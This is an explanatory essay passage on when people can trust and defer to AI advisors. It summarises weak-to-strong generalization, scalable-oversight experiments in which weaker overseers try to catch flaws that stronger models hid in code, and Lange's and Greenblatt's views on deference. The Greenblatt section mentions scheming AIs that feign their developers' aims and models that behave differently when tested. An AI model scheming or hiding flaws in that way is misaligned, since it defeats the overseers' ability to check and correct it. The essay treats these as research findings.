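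"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and measured how much of the performance gap the strong models closed. If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, the strong model has recovered half of the gap. The strong models usually did better than the weaker models that supervised them. On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

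A student can surpass its teacher in this way because it already has much of the relevant knowledge from earlier training. The labels mainly indicate which task to do, and the student may ignore errors that follow no pattern. When the researchers also encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers if they conflicted with the labels, it recovered nearly 80% of the gap. Encouraging this would be risky in a model that was confidently wrong or dishonest.

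The method did much worse when models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, a task closer to judging advice than the language tasks are. The stronger models typically recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task. Human supervisors may also make more systematic mistakes than a small model does, and a strong model could learn those mistakes along with the task.

In a later study, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models of different strengths compete in four games and used the results to estimate how often a weaker overseer would succeed against a much stronger opponent. For the same large gap in general ability, the estimate was about 52% in debate but 9% to 14% in the other three games, one of which involved finding a flaw the stronger model had hidden in code. The estimates fell further as the gap grew.

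The 2026 experiments on critics and peer prediction suggest that weak judges need something to compare an answer with, such as a critic's objections or another model's answer.

In all of these experiments, the researchers could tell whether supervision worked only because they had the right answers or knew what the stronger model was hiding. A minister who relies on the same methods for questions of strategy has to assume that they also work on problems without known answers.

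### Letting the AI's view replace one's own

Even after an AI has earned her trust, a novice still has to decide what to do with her own opinion. If she defers, she adopts the advisor's judgement without checking it. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's judgement should replace a person's own reasons rather than be weighed against them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) calls this view, when applied to AI systems, "AI Preemptionism".

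The main argument for deferring to the advisor is its track record. Suppose a patient is right about 60% of yes-or-no questions, the AI is right about 95%, and their errors are independent. In 100 questions, they disagree on 41. The AI is right on 38 of those and she is right on 3. If she always follows the AI, she is right 95% of the time. If she follows her own opinion in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, her accuracy falls to 77.5%.

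Lange thinks that three familiar objections to this view are more serious when the authority is an AI:

- **The authority may have overlooked something.** Users may be so impressed by an AI's success that they assume it has already considered whatever they know.
- **A person may be trusting the wrong authority.** If an AI also influences which information she sees, she may never come across a reason to doubt it.
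- **She gives up her own reasons and gets nothing in return.** A doctor who adopts an AI's diagnosis without understanding it can no longer explain or correct it.

The last objection is weaker for a patient than for her doctor, because the patient has few medical reasons of her own to give up. The objection also depends on how opaque the AI is. Current chatbots give plenty of reasons for their answers, although these may not be the reasons that produced the answers.

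### Weighing it with everything else

On Lange's alternative, the AI's answer counts as strong evidence but does not replace the user's other evidence. She defers by default, and withholds or reconsiders her deference in four situations:

1. The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the AI.
2. There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making certain errors.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees with it.
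4. She has reasons of her own that the AI plausibly did not consider.

For a novice with no special information, this leads to almost the same decisions as preemption. In the example above, the patient's disagreement lowers the probability that the AI is right from 95% to 38/41, or about 93%. Her opinion deserves hardly any weight, so she should still follow the AI.

The two views lead to different conclusions when she knows something the AI does not. Suppose her pain began the day after she started a new medicine, but she didn't think to mention it. Her information could matter more than the AI's greater skill, because the AI answered without knowing about the medicine. Lange suggests that users can give the AI such information and ask again. This is usually better than deciding alone what the information implies. If the AI changes its answer, she has improved the advice. If it doesn't,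 she can ask whether the new fact matters and why.

The other conditions get harder to apply as AI improves. Once an AI surpasses the best human, the only comparably reliable authority may be another AI, which may share its errors. A novice can't detect bias that every expert has missed. The first condition is the most demanding, because it is unclear how anyone could validate an AI on questions that neither a machine nor events can settle. Taken strictly, it means a minister should not defer to the AI on such questions at all, however good it is at mathematics.

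When his paper appeared, Lange thought few AI systems met the requirements for deference, though some medical imaging systems came close. AI systems have since become much more capable, but he also asks for continuing checks of their reliability and ways for users to notice when deference is no longer justified, which greater capability does not provide.

His view also gives experts a reason to keep practising. If surgeons always accept the AI's recommendation, they may lose the ability to notice when it is advising outside its field. The patient would then have fewer people whose expertise she could rely on, even for questions that human experts could once answer well enough.

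### Deferring no further than necessary

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt considers deference on a much larger scale, with AIs doing nearly all the work of making their successors safe, managing other serious risks and deciding strategy. Much of this work is open-ended, and people could not check it effectively. He expects that avoiding such deference will become increasingly impractical as AIs improve. If developers do hand over this work, he thinks they should use AIs only slightly more capable than the work requires.

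He gives several reasons. Less capable AIs are less likely to be "schemers", which pretend to share their developers' aims while pursuing others. People can oversee less capable AIs' work more easily and would have a better chance of stopping them. These AIs could still be very productive, since one with the ability of a top human expert might run more than 30 times as fast as a human. It would not have to be perfect, as long as it could make the next generation more trustworthy than itself.

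A patient choosing between two AI advisors faces a similar trade-off. Suppose one is right 88% of the time, and surgeons can still check its work. The other is stronger and is right 95% of the time if it is honest, but nobody can check its work. If there is a 10% chance that the stronger AI is misleading her, in which case it is right only 20% of the time, its average accuracy is 87.5%, so she does slightly better with the weaker one.

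Greenblatt mostly assumes that developers have dealt separately with scheming. He also sets aside other problems that could make tests misleading, such as tampering with the training data and models that behave differently because they know they are being tested. This lets him focus on whether an AI would do hard-to-check work well. But a person deciding whether to trust an AI still has to consider these problems, because they affect whether its good behaviour is evidence that it can be trusted.

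He considers hurried deference very risky and would much prefer more time for safety research. He is also unsure whether each generation of AIs would keep making the next more trustworthy. If the first AI makes subtle errors in judging strategy, it may train its successor by the same flawed standard. But people could defer only partly, relying on AIs for some tasks and keeping strategic decisions for themselves until they had better reason to hand those over.

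*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives a reason to divide tasks this way. Kapoor and his colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI will first surpass every human mostly on questions where machines or events can confirm its answers. Experts would remain good enough to judge its advice on strategy for longer, which makes the argument from missing experts less pressing.

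The uneven progress could still mislead a user. Someone who hears that an AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis may trust it more about a war or an election than its record on those subjects justifies.

The gap is also hard to measure where it matters most. Suppose a panel of experienced diplomats rates an AI's negotiating strategy as poor. The AI may have misunderstood the other country, or it may have noticed something that the diplomats missed. If their judgement is the only measure, the strategy gets the same low rating in either case.
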